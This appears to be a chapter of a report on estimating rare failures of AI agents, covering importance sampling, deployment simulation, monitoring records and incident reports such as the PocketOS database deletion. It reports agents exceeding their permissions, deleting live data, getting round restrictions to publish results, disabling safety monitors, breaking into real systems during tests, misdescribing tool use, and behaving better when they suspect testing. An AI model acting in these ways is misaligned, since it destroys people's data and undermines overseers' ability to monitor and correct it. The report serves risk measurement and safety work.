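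Even rewording a request can change a model's behavior, as it did in the robustness tests of Rabanser and colleagues. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without changing the meaning or trying to trick the model being tested. When asked how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to the original wording, but 19% for the riskiest of the 25 rewordings. Most rewordings will have mattered less, since this was the most extreme of many.

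Angell and colleagues could still forecast the worst cases well when they split the 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% of them to predict the other 70%. A random split gives both groups the same mix of topics and phrasings, so this doesn't show that the forecasts would stay accurate if people used the model differently.

### Making the failure common

Importance sampling estimates how often a model fails by running an altered copy that fails much more often. Each run counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to do the same thing. In the following example, an agent loses a customer table if it makes three bad choices in a row.

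| Choice | Probability in the original model | Probability in the altered copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the check of which database is connected | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 | 0.04 |
| Write a command that deletes the whole table | 1 in 40 | 1 in 2 | 0.05 |
| Run the command without asking | 1 in 50 | 2 in 5 | 0.05 |
| All three | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.0001 |

In 1,000 runs, the altered copy deletes the table about 100 times. Each deletion counts as 0.0001 of a failure, so the estimate for the original model is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. A developer would need about 11 million runs of the original model to get the same precision.

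In general, the estimate from N runs of the copy is

(1/N) × Σ Φ(y) × p(y)/q(y),

where Φ(y) is 1 if run y contains the failure and 0 if not, p(y) is the probability of that exact run under the original model, and q(y) is its probability under the copy. The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the weight of the run. Nobody needs to know the failure rate beforehand, because each model computes a probability for every token, and the product of these gives the probability of everything the agent wrote. The responses of the tools cancel out of the ratio if both models work in the same environment.

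In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied importance sampling to very small models of one, two and four layers, altering the inputs rather than the model. The models always wrote their most probable next token, and Wu and Hilton wanted to estimate how often a random input would produce a particular token. They measured these rates by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, and chose tokens that came up between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each method then had to estimate the rates using only as much computing power as 65,536 inputs would need.

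Importance sampling did best, but it works only if it can find inputs that trigger the rare output. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. One version splits the activations from each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This version was less accurate overall than importance sampling, but it can give an estimate even when nobody has found a triggering input.

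Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest outputs, searching for inputs that produce them often finds nothing, which gives an estimate of zero. Recombining activations tends to give estimates that are too high, because the two parts aren't independent. Parulekar and Liu propose a less biased method, but they found that the version biased towards overestimation can still be the better choice when underestimates do much more harm. That is usually the case for an agent with write access. An overestimate might delay its release by a month, whereas a company that sees an estimate of zero might give the agent the only copy of its customer records.

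### From rare tokens to harmful answers

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to harmful answers from five openly available models. They first showed that testing a single answer per request can miss both rare failures and differences between models. On 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when they always chose the most probable next token. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

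To make harmful answers more common, Angell and colleagues compared a model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and added the average difference to its activations as it generated text. They could vary the strength of this change, and could switch back to the original model after the first few tokens to keep the answers closer to ones it might give. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With 500 samples, for example, it could estimate a harmful-answer rate of about 1 in 10,000.

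Angell and colleagues checked those estimates only roughly, by comparing them with 10,000 ordinary samples, which contain only about one harmful answer if the true rate is 1 in 10,000. They also left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answers. Their estimates for much rarer answers, some below one in a billion, may be right, but this comparison can't confirm them. A language model judged which answers were harmful, and every request involved a single answer with no tools.

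Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion and checked their results much more carefully. They trained the altered copy step by step to make the rare event more likely, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model. When the weights became too uneven, the training procedure automatically increased the penalty.

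Most of the events were very simple, such as the word "Sorceress" appearing in a continuation of "Once upon a time". Simple events made an accurate check possible, because the original model computes a probability for that word at every step, even if it never writes the word. Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which are tiny by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

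For words that GPT-2 produces with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, Yang and colleagues needed about 1,100 samples from the altered copy to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, compared with about 92 million for ordinary sampling. Even when they included the training of the copy, their method was about 950 times more efficient.

The advantage shrank when an event required several things to happen. If three chosen words had to appear in any order, the method was at most 11 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, and it was less efficient for the more common of these events. The copy had to learn every order in which the words could appear. The gains were also generally smaller on Gemma-2 than on the smaller GPT-2. Both results are discouraging for applying the method to agents, which run on far larger models and whose worst failures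 often require several mistakes.

### Long runs and missed routes to failure

The outputs in these experiments had at most 50 tokens, but an agent can write many thousands in one run. The weight of a run is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the original and the copy accumulate. As a rough illustration, if each token randomly multiplied or divided the weight by 1.1, the weight would typically change by a factor of about two after 50 tokens and about 14,000 after 10,000 tokens. A few runs with enormous weights can then determine the whole estimate, and another set of runs may give a very different one.

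Yang and colleagues found no such breakdown between 10 and 50 tokens, where their method remained far more efficient than ordinary sampling. They credit the penalty, which limits how much the copy can differ from the original at each token. It is not known whether the penalty would be enough for a run 1,000 times as long. A developer could also alter only the few steps at which an agent decides whether to delete something, as Angell and colleagues did with the first tokens of an answer. The developer would then have to know which steps matter.

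Importance sampling can also give a stable but wrong estimate. Suppose the original model loses the customer table either by running a faulty merging script or by restoring an old backup over the live data, and each happens in 1 run in 200,000. The altered copy runs the faulty script in 10% of runs but restores the old backup in only 1 run in a million. In a test of 1,000 runs, the faulty script would almost certainly cause every loss, so the estimate would be about 1 in 200,000, half the true rate, and nothing in the results would look suspicious. If the backup mistake did occur, that one run would have a weight of 5 and raise the estimate to about 1 in 200, which is 500 times the true rate.

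Yang and colleagues warn that even using weights can create false confidence in this way, because the copy may never have tried the route to failure that matters most. They therefore advise training the copy towards a condition that is too broad rather than too narrow. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, a developer can train the copy to issue delete commands. In many runs the copy will try to delete data without the permissions, which is harmless and only wastes computing time. A copy trained on one way of gaining permissions could miss all the others.

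The developer still has to name the failure first, because nobody can train a copy to make an unspecified mistake. The method of Angell and colleagues also needs examples of the bad behaviour, and Jones and colleagues have to decide which behaviour to measure. A developer who uses these methods to look for database deletions can find an unexpected route to one, but won't learn that the agent also sends customers' addresses to the wrong people.

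### Estimates without access to the model

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, private, so customers can't alter the models and can only send inputs and read outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare behaviour under this restriction in stages. To estimate the chance of an extremely long answer, for example, a tester can first find the length that one answer in ten exceeds. The tester then varies the prompts that produced those longer answers and finds the length that a tenth of the new answers exceed. After four such stages, the chance of an answer exceeding the final length is 1 in 10,000.

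Eshra and colleagues used the method on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, and it produced estimates with as few as 200 queries. They studied excessively long answers on all twelve models, and heavy repetition on only the open ones. Both behaviours suit the method because they vary by degree. Deleting a database table has no obvious halfway point, though a tester could define stages such as connecting to the live database, writing a delete command and running it.

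The prompts came from a random procedure based on another model's vocabulary, not from users, so Eshra and colleagues describe their probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. The probabilities might help a company choose between two vendors, but the company can't use them to predict how many failures it will have in a year.

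In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrow another gradual method from physics, where researchers use it to study rare changes in molecules. The method cuts a text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and then keeps or rejects the new version, favoring unusual results. They used it to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it worked for moderately rare ones but never produced any with a probability below about one in 100,000.

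A developer might prefer a guarantee to an estimate. Eshra and colleagues mention methods that give probabilistic guarantees for a specified set of prompts or conversations, but say that these have too little resolution for very rare behaviour. A guarantee based only on random runs is still subject to the rule of three, and it applies only to the set of inputs for which it was calculated.

### Replaying real conversations

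OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct way to get realistic inputs. The company takes recent conversations between users and an older model and replaces the older model's answer with one from the new model. It searches the new answers for unwanted behaviour and uses the rate it finds as a forecast. After release, it can compare the forecast with what the model did.

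In June 2026, OpenAI reported results from about 1.3 million conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The company tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. It registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance and made those for earlier models in hindsight. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

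For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the forecasts were considerably better than two simpler ones. One assumed the new model would behave like the old one, and the other used the deliberately difficult prompts that OpenAI otherwise relies on for launch decisions.

OpenAI also measured how much of the error came from the simulation and how much from changing inputs. For the first, it simulated an already released model and compared the results with that model's real conversations. For the second, it compared forecasts from conversations before a release with forecasts from conversations after it. Most of the error, including most of the largest errors, came from the simulation. This gives some reassurance about changing inputs, the problem that Jones and colleagues left open, at least for successive versions of the same chatbot and for behaviour common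 enough to count. Inputs change far more when a company gives an agent write access for the first time.

Outsiders can do something similar with public data. OpenAI repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the company's own recent conversations.

Simulation can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. GPT-5.1 had a habit of using a browser tool as a calculator and presenting this to the user as a search. OpenAI says an automated review of simulated conversations would have found it before release, and that the habit was the only new kind of misbehaviour in the conversations studied. The second claim depends on the company's own reviews. If those reviews can't detect a kind of failure, it will be missing from both the forecast and the record OpenAI uses to check the forecast.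 Some of the reviews also rely on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative in future models.

### Whether the model can tell

The models in the covert-action tests described earlier often suspected they were being tested and behaved better as a result. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. The model labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of those from conventional tests such as SWE-bench.

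OpenAI also searched the models' reasoning for mentions of being tested and of oversight. Simulated conversations again closely resembled real ones, a considerable advantage over invented scenarios.

### Agents with imitated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the agent acts on files and websites that have changed since the original run. Repeating the job on a live system could also do real damage. OpenAI therefore had a second language model imitate the tools. When the agent ran a command, the second model wrote the output the command would probably have produced.

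For this experiment, OpenAI used 120,000 runs in which its employees had worked with agents based on GPT-5.4, and it simulated the same work with GPT-5.5. At first, a judge trying to distinguish real runs from simulated ones mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the imitating model the original run, the project's files as they had been at the time, a database of earlier commands and their outputs, and permission to read some live sources. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

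As a further check, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 redo its own work. The rates of misbehaviour were only just within the margin of error of the original rates. Without giving GPT-5.5 access to anyone's files, OpenAI also found that it behaved worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

A simulated database can behave realistically and still lack the details that could lead to a rare failure. The project's files might not show that the agent's credential also covers the backups, or that the off-site copy is out of date. The model simulating the database would have to fill in those details, probably with ordinary ones. OpenAI's judge compared runs as a whole, so a simulation could pass that comparison 49.5% of the time even if it got every rare and dangerous setup wrong.

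OpenAI currently simulates one response in each conversation. An agent's response can include many commands, but the simulation stops before the user's next message. The old model produced all the earlier responses, so the simulation doesn't test how the new model handles the results of its own actions in earlier turns, such as a temporary table it created three hours before. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates, but those estimates concerned fairly common behaviour. Errors that compound over long runs might have a bigger effect on rare failures.

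Finally, the number of runs limits how rare a failure a simulation can detect. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends deliberate searches for anything rarer. A simulation of 120,000 agent runs with no failures could rule out only failure rates above 1 in 40,000. If an agent caused a $10 million disaster in 1 run in 100,000, like agent B in the earlier example, a simulation of that size would have a 30% chance of containing no disasters.

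### Which failures each method would find

The methods fail in different cases, which the table illustrates with an unexpected habit like GPT-5.1's and three kinds of disaster from earlier examples.

| Failure | Extrapolation | Importance sampling | Replaying 120,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad habit that nobody expected, in 1 run in 1,000 | No, because nobody would measure it | No, because nobody would train a copy to do it | Yes, if reviewers recognise it |
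| Destroying $10 million of data, in 1 run in 100,000 | Perhaps, if the risk rises smoothly from job to job | Perhaps, if the weights stay stable over a long run | 70% chance of at least one case |
| Wiping the wrong database because of a shared name that no past job contained | No | Only if a tester adds the shared name | No |
| Permanent loss that requires five conditions, in 3 runs in 10 million | Very unlikely | Only if a tester sets up the conditions | 4% chance at best |

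The last row looks better if the developer counts dangerous actions instead of permanent losses. In the invoice example, the agent deleted the wrong records in 1 run in 400, so a replay of 120,000 such jobs would contain about 300 of these deletions. The imitated tools wouldn't have to reproduce the state of the backups accurately, because the developer would count each wrong delete command whether or not the records could be restored.

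A developer could also combine the methods by taking realistic inputs from past jobs, using importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probability of a destructive command on each one, and extrapolating the results to a year of work. Angell and colleagues intended their estimates for this kind of use, since Jones and colleagues had mostly relied on the probability of a single fixed sentence. The methods' errors would also combine. If the elicitation probabilities were wrong by a factor of ten, the fitted line would start in the wrong place, and the forecast for a full year could be wrong by much more.

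Such a forecast would be hard to check before release. Yang and colleagues could verify a probability of one in a billion only because they chose events that the original model's own calculations reveal, and the deletion of important data isn't one of them. Confirming that an agent destroys a database once in 10 million runs would require observing tens of millions of runs, and agents make that many only once customers are using them.

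## Monitoring records from agents in use

Once an agent is in use, its developer can count its failures. The count gives a failure rate only if the total number of runs is also known, and public collections of incidents usually lack that total. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events that became public between 2022 and 2026. In 336 of them, an agent built on generative AI took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) caused actual harm. Because the registry also contains researchers' demonstrations and weaknesses reported before they caused damage, the 24% is not the share of all agent failures that do harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates.

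AI companies have better data on the agents their own staff use. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 triggered an alert of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real run triggered an alert at the highest level.

### Zero alerts in 30 million runs

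If "tens of millions" means 30 million runs, the rule of three puts the rate of top-level alerts below 3 in 30 million, or 1 in 10 million. The limit would be about 1 in 7 million with 20 million runs and 1 in 30 million with 90 million. A clean replay of 120,000 runs before release could rule out only rates above 1 in 40,000.

This limit applies to alerts, but an operator wants a limit on disasters. OpenAI reserves the highest level for the most serious kinds of misalignment, such as coherent scheming, in which a model consistently works towards a hidden goal of its own. An agent that wipes the live database because the staging copy has the same name isn't scheming, so the monitor might give that mistake a lower grade or raise no alert at all. The 30 million runs could therefore include some wiped databases.

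The moderate alerts come to about 1 run in 30,000, but this isn't a disaster rate either, because many of the alerts were tests and an alert doesn't measure how much anybody lost.

The limit also depends on how many serious failures the monitor recognises. If it recognises a share s of them, the upper limit after N runs without an alert is

p ≤ 3 / (s × N).

| Share of serious failures recognised | Upper limit after 30 million runs without an alert |
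|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 1 in 5 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| None | No limit |

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they might have missed. If there had been 30 such reports, the rule of three would put the monitor's miss rate below about 10%. But that bound would apply only to failures that employees notice, which are probably also the easiest for a monitor to recognise. If an agent deletes a file that nobody needs until next year, employees and the monitor may both miss it.

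A better check is to plant known failures and count how many the monitor catches. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from such tests, but the number caught shows how well the monitor works only if the number missed is also known.

Some runs had no working monitor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that monitors covered most internal coding work but not the evaluations in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research also found gaps in the monitoring in place on 21 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). An agent can also remove the record of its own failure. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two OpenAI agents that disabled or weakened safety monitoring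 during coding jobs in October.

### A clean record that was wrong

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found none of them until this review. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

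Before the review, anyone who applied the rule of three to those runs would have put the rate of such break-ins below 1 in 47,000. The actual rate was 1 in 23,500, twice that limit. The runs were tests of hacking skill in which the model was instructed to attack something, so neither rate applies to ordinary work. The delay in finding the break-ins is more relevant to ordinary work, because a company that stores its runs without reading them can go months without learning of a serious failure.

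Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, whose website had the same name as the fictional company in the test. Because those four runs shared a cause, the six are better counted as three failures.

OpenAI's 30 million runs may also amount to far fewer independent trials. Suppose they came from 10,000 projects with 3,000 runs each, and a disaster is possible only in projects where the agent's credential also covers the backups. If such projects nearly always end in a disaster, a record with no disasters puts their share below 3 in 10,000. That bound is useful for OpenAI's own projects, but the holiday-flat company has a different database, different backups and probably fewer engineers watching.

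The limit also has to be calculated separately for each model. If five models had each done a fifth of the runs, each would have 6 million, enough to rule out only rates above 1 in 2 million. A model that hasn't started work has no runs from which to calculate a limit.

### A new model for very long tasks

OpenAI had to pause access to its long-running model because it behaved differently from earlier ones. When earlier models met a restriction, OpenAI writes, they stopped and returned to the user, but the new model often kept looking for a way past it. In one case, the company had told it to share its results only on an internal chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on called for submissions on a public website. The model spent about an hour getting past the restriction and then published its results on the public website. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems'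 private solutions to the problem it was working on.

OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. This did little harm, but if the model had published a list of customers, people would likewise have seen it before the page was closed.

These failures might not have counted as scheming, so they don't contradict the March figures. But they show why a record from older models can't be applied to a new one. This model's persistence made it more dangerous, but also made it useful; OpenAI says the model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The models a company most wants for long, difficult jobs may therefore be the ones that behave least like the models with a long record.

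### Actions that look acceptable one at a time

Many safeguards judge each action separately. They block forbidden actions and ask the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI concluded that this was no longer enough for runs lasting hours or days, because a series of acceptable actions can produce a result nobody would approve. In the invoice job, for example, an agent might do the following:

1. Copy the customer table to a temporary table.
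2. Delete an old backup because the disk is full.
3. Empty the customer table to make room for the merged records.
4. Delete the temporary table to tidy up.

All four actions are ordinary database work. But if the merged records failed to load after the third step, the fourth deletes the last copy of the company's customer records. A safeguard that examines only the fourth action can't distinguish it from thousands of harmless clean-ups, so it has to interrupt the user for all of them or none. A monitor that follows the whole run can check whether another copy exists.

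Several weak signs of trouble can also amount to strong evidence. Suppose an agent is working around a restriction in one run in 1,000, and slightly odd actions are 1.5 times as likely in those runs as in normal ones. One odd action raises the chance that the agent is working around a restriction from 0.1% to 0.15%, which is hardly enough to justify an alert. Twenty odd actions multiply the odds by 1.5^20, or about 3,300, and raise the chance to about 77%. The real figure would be lower if odd actions tend to occur together for an innocent reason, such as a broken tool.

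OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole run as it develops. It can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to let the agent continue. OpenAI also made long runs easier for users to inspect. It reports that better performance on the evaluations it had built from the earlier failures led to safer behaviour in use, which is some evidence that the tests resembled real work.

OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them specifically on this helped. Forgetting could cause the hazard rate of some failures to rise during a run. For example, an agent told at the start not to touch the live database might comply for three hours and then forget the instruction. OpenAI doesn't give figures for this effect, so the finding doesn't settle the dispute about hazard rates.

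Pausing a run helps only if the monitor reacts before the damage is complete. When a model reached the internet during training in September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is fast enough to interrupt a break-in that takes days, but too slow to stop an agent from deleting a customer table, which can take less than a second.

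### Replaying known failures

Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity.

This was probably an easier test than real work, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying those same failures. Some replays may also have given the monitor no failure to catch, because the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour. Its outputs are random, and OpenAI couldn't recreate every situation exactly.

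The grading of one missed action is debatable. When its commands kept hanging, the model tried to kill every process on the machine that it had permission to stop. The command timed out and did nothing, so the failure was minor if judged by its effect. But the same command could have destroyed somebody's week-long calculation on a machine that was running one.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. This is weaker evidence than the March record because only a limited group could use the model. Even if that group had completed 10,000 runs without a serious circumvention, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,300.

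### How much freedom users give

The damage an agent does also depends on how often it takes irreversible actions and whether anyone is watching when it does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its Claude models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all the actions.

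Irreversible actions are more common when counted by run than by action. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible and they were spread at random, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of at least one, and a run of 1,000 would have eight on average. They probably cluster in certain jobs, though, so many runs would have none and some would have dozens.

Most irreversible actions are harmless, and the 0.8% figure would count a routine email the same way as the deletion of a company's only backup. Claude itself classified the actions, using the context of each one. Anthropic could not link actions from the same run, so the study couldn't have identified the clean-up in the invoice example, which was dangerous because of what had happened two steps earlier. Claude also couldn't reliably distinguish real systems from tests, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

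Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

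Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee agents, but they watch what the agent does and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving every action. This seems sensible for code, where users can test the result and restore an earlier version, but it works badly for actions that can't be undone.

The trend may also partly reflect who keeps using the product. A user whose agent deleted a week of work in the tenth session may quit before reaching the 750th. Experienced users would then be more likely to have been lucky or to have less risky work, and they would have good reason to require fewer approvals.

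Anthropic reports that oversight was also lighter on complex tasks, where people appeared to be involved in 67% of actions, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks. One reason is that approving a thousand steps one by one is impractical, even though long runs carry more risk.

### Whether reliability earns trust

If users relax their oversight as an agent improves, some of the safety gain is lost. Suppose users who approve every action stop 90% of the agent's disasters, while those who only interrupt it stop half. If the share of sessions without approvals rises from 20% to 40%, the share of disasters that get through rises from 18% to 26%. The agent would have to cause about 31% fewer disasters for the number that get through to stay the same.

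Anthropic's data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may have come to trust the agent more, or they may have had fewer mistakes to correct.

Whether fewer failures explain the 39% fall in interventions depends on the starting success rate. If the rate rose from 30% to 60%, failures fell by 43%, which could explain the whole fall in interventions. If it rose from 10% to 20%, failures fell by only 11%, and users were probably letting more mistakes pass. The comparison is rough because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the interventions cover all sessions. A company could plant the same mistakes in the work of a reliable agent and an unreliable one to test whether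 users catch fewer of them when the agent is reliable.

Users may also grant more freedom for reasons unrelated to a better model. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. Anthropic points out that the increase was smooth across model releases. Growing trust, more ambitious tasks or product improvements could explain it. The trend later reversed slightly as many new users joined.

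### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, but they also think that the largest losses are growing. If incidents per use fall to a fifth of their earlier rate and the average loss per incident rises fivefold, the expected loss per use stays the same.

The estimate measures incidents by averaging press reports collected in a public database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as those on banned accounts and prohibited content. It measures usage by averaging numbers of users, messages, tokens and business spending. Most of this data concerns consumers using chatbots. None of the series counts agents' runs, and the companies' figures include harm they prevented.

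Removing any single series still leaves the 2025 ratio of incidents to use between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level, so the fall doesn't depend on any one series. But there are only three yearly figures, and some series have no data for 2023. This check also wouldn't detect a bias shared by several sources. Trout and colleagues suspect that the public database misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, and businesses have good reasons to keep their failures private. Recorded incidents could then fall relative to use even if the systems were no safer.

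The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement than the combined index, which implies a fall of about 55% a year. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%.

OpenAI may have become better at finding abuse, which would raise the number of reports and hide some of the improvement. The same problem affects counts of agents' failures. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. If its count rises afterwards, the agents may be failing more often, or staff may be reporting more of what they see.

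The evidence for growing losses is thinner and consists mainly of a few court cases. Trout and colleagues add recent wrongful-death lawsuits, which have not yet led to payments but which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

The largest loss on record also tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if the typical incident is no worse. Under the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, four times as many incidents make the typical largest loss about 3.5 times as big. Incidents roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, so a few record losses are weak evidence that the tail has become heavier. To tell whether it has, insurers would need the size of every loss, including small ones that never lead to a lawsuit or news report.

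## Reports of destructive incidents

Unlike an incident rate, a detailed report of a single incident often shows how an agent came to destroy something, because it gives the order of events, the agent's permissions and the state of the backups. Most of these reports come from the person who lost the data, and the story sometimes changes within days.

### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted its live database in nine seconds. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes these steps:

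1. During a routine job in the staging environment, the agent ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for a token that would let it give Railway commands, and found one in a file unrelated to the job.
4. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete volumes.
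5. The agent sent a single deletion command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume held the live database and also its backups.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

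The table separates what the agent did from the weaknesses around it.

| Condition | Agent or surroundings | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| A credential in staging didn't match | Surroundings | The agent would have had nothing to fix |
| The agent chose deletion and didn't ask | Agent | An unfinished job |
| A file within the agent's reach held a token | Surroundings | The agent couldn't have sent the command |
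| The agent used a token meant for another purpose | Agent | The same |
| The token could delete live data | Surroundings | Railway would have refused the command |
| The agent didn't check what the volume held | Agent | It might have seen that the data was live |
| The deletion took effect at once | Surroundings | Somebody could have cancelled it |
| The backups were on the same volume | Surroundings | Crane could have restored a recent copy |

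Most of the weaknesses in the agent's surroundings were permanent, so the eight conditions did not all have to coincide by chance. Once the token was in the file, the deletion required only the credential problem and the agent's own choices. Crane overstates the case in calling the deletion inevitable, since an agent that stopped to ask would have prevented it. But he is right that the same setup would have turned many different mistakes into the same loss.

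Crane reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to his first message that this shouldn't be possible and that Railway had evaluations for it. Those evaluations evidently missed this route.

### Where the accounts of PocketOS conflict

Railway published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a few days later. In it, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live volume. He adds that the agent used an old route into Railway's system, through which deletions took effect immediately. Deletions through the company's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, and Railway has since added the same delay to the old route.

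Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower access. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations, environments or resources, so each one had full access. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single environment of a single project, and that this one had the widest access available. He also admits that Railway's process made the widest token the easiest to create.

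Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab describes fine-grained permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf, and doesn't mention an ordinary token limited to managing domains. A token for the live site's domains would presumably have needed access to the live environment, where the database was.

They also gave different accounts of the backups. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the backups were lost with the volume and that Railway couldn't say whether it could recover anything. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. He says the customer now has all its data.

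Crane later confirmed the recovery in a post, which Tom's Hardware reproduces in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The article describes the data as restored "apparently in full". In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports for ABC News that Cooper and Crane both said publicly that the restoration took 30 minutes. Those 30 minutes began when the two men got in touch, long after the deletion.

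Other reports still describe a permanent loss. Techzine writes that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the data from recent months, and heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the company continued with the three-month-old backup. Both match Crane's first post, and neither offers evidence against the later recovery. Railway's version is more believable on this point because Crane agreed with it, even though he had been furious with Railway and had contacted lawyers.

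The early version of the story also appears in databases that researchers use. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-written summary, records "significant data loss". Anyone who estimated the damage from agent failures using entries like this would count a weekend of disruption as the loss of three months of records.

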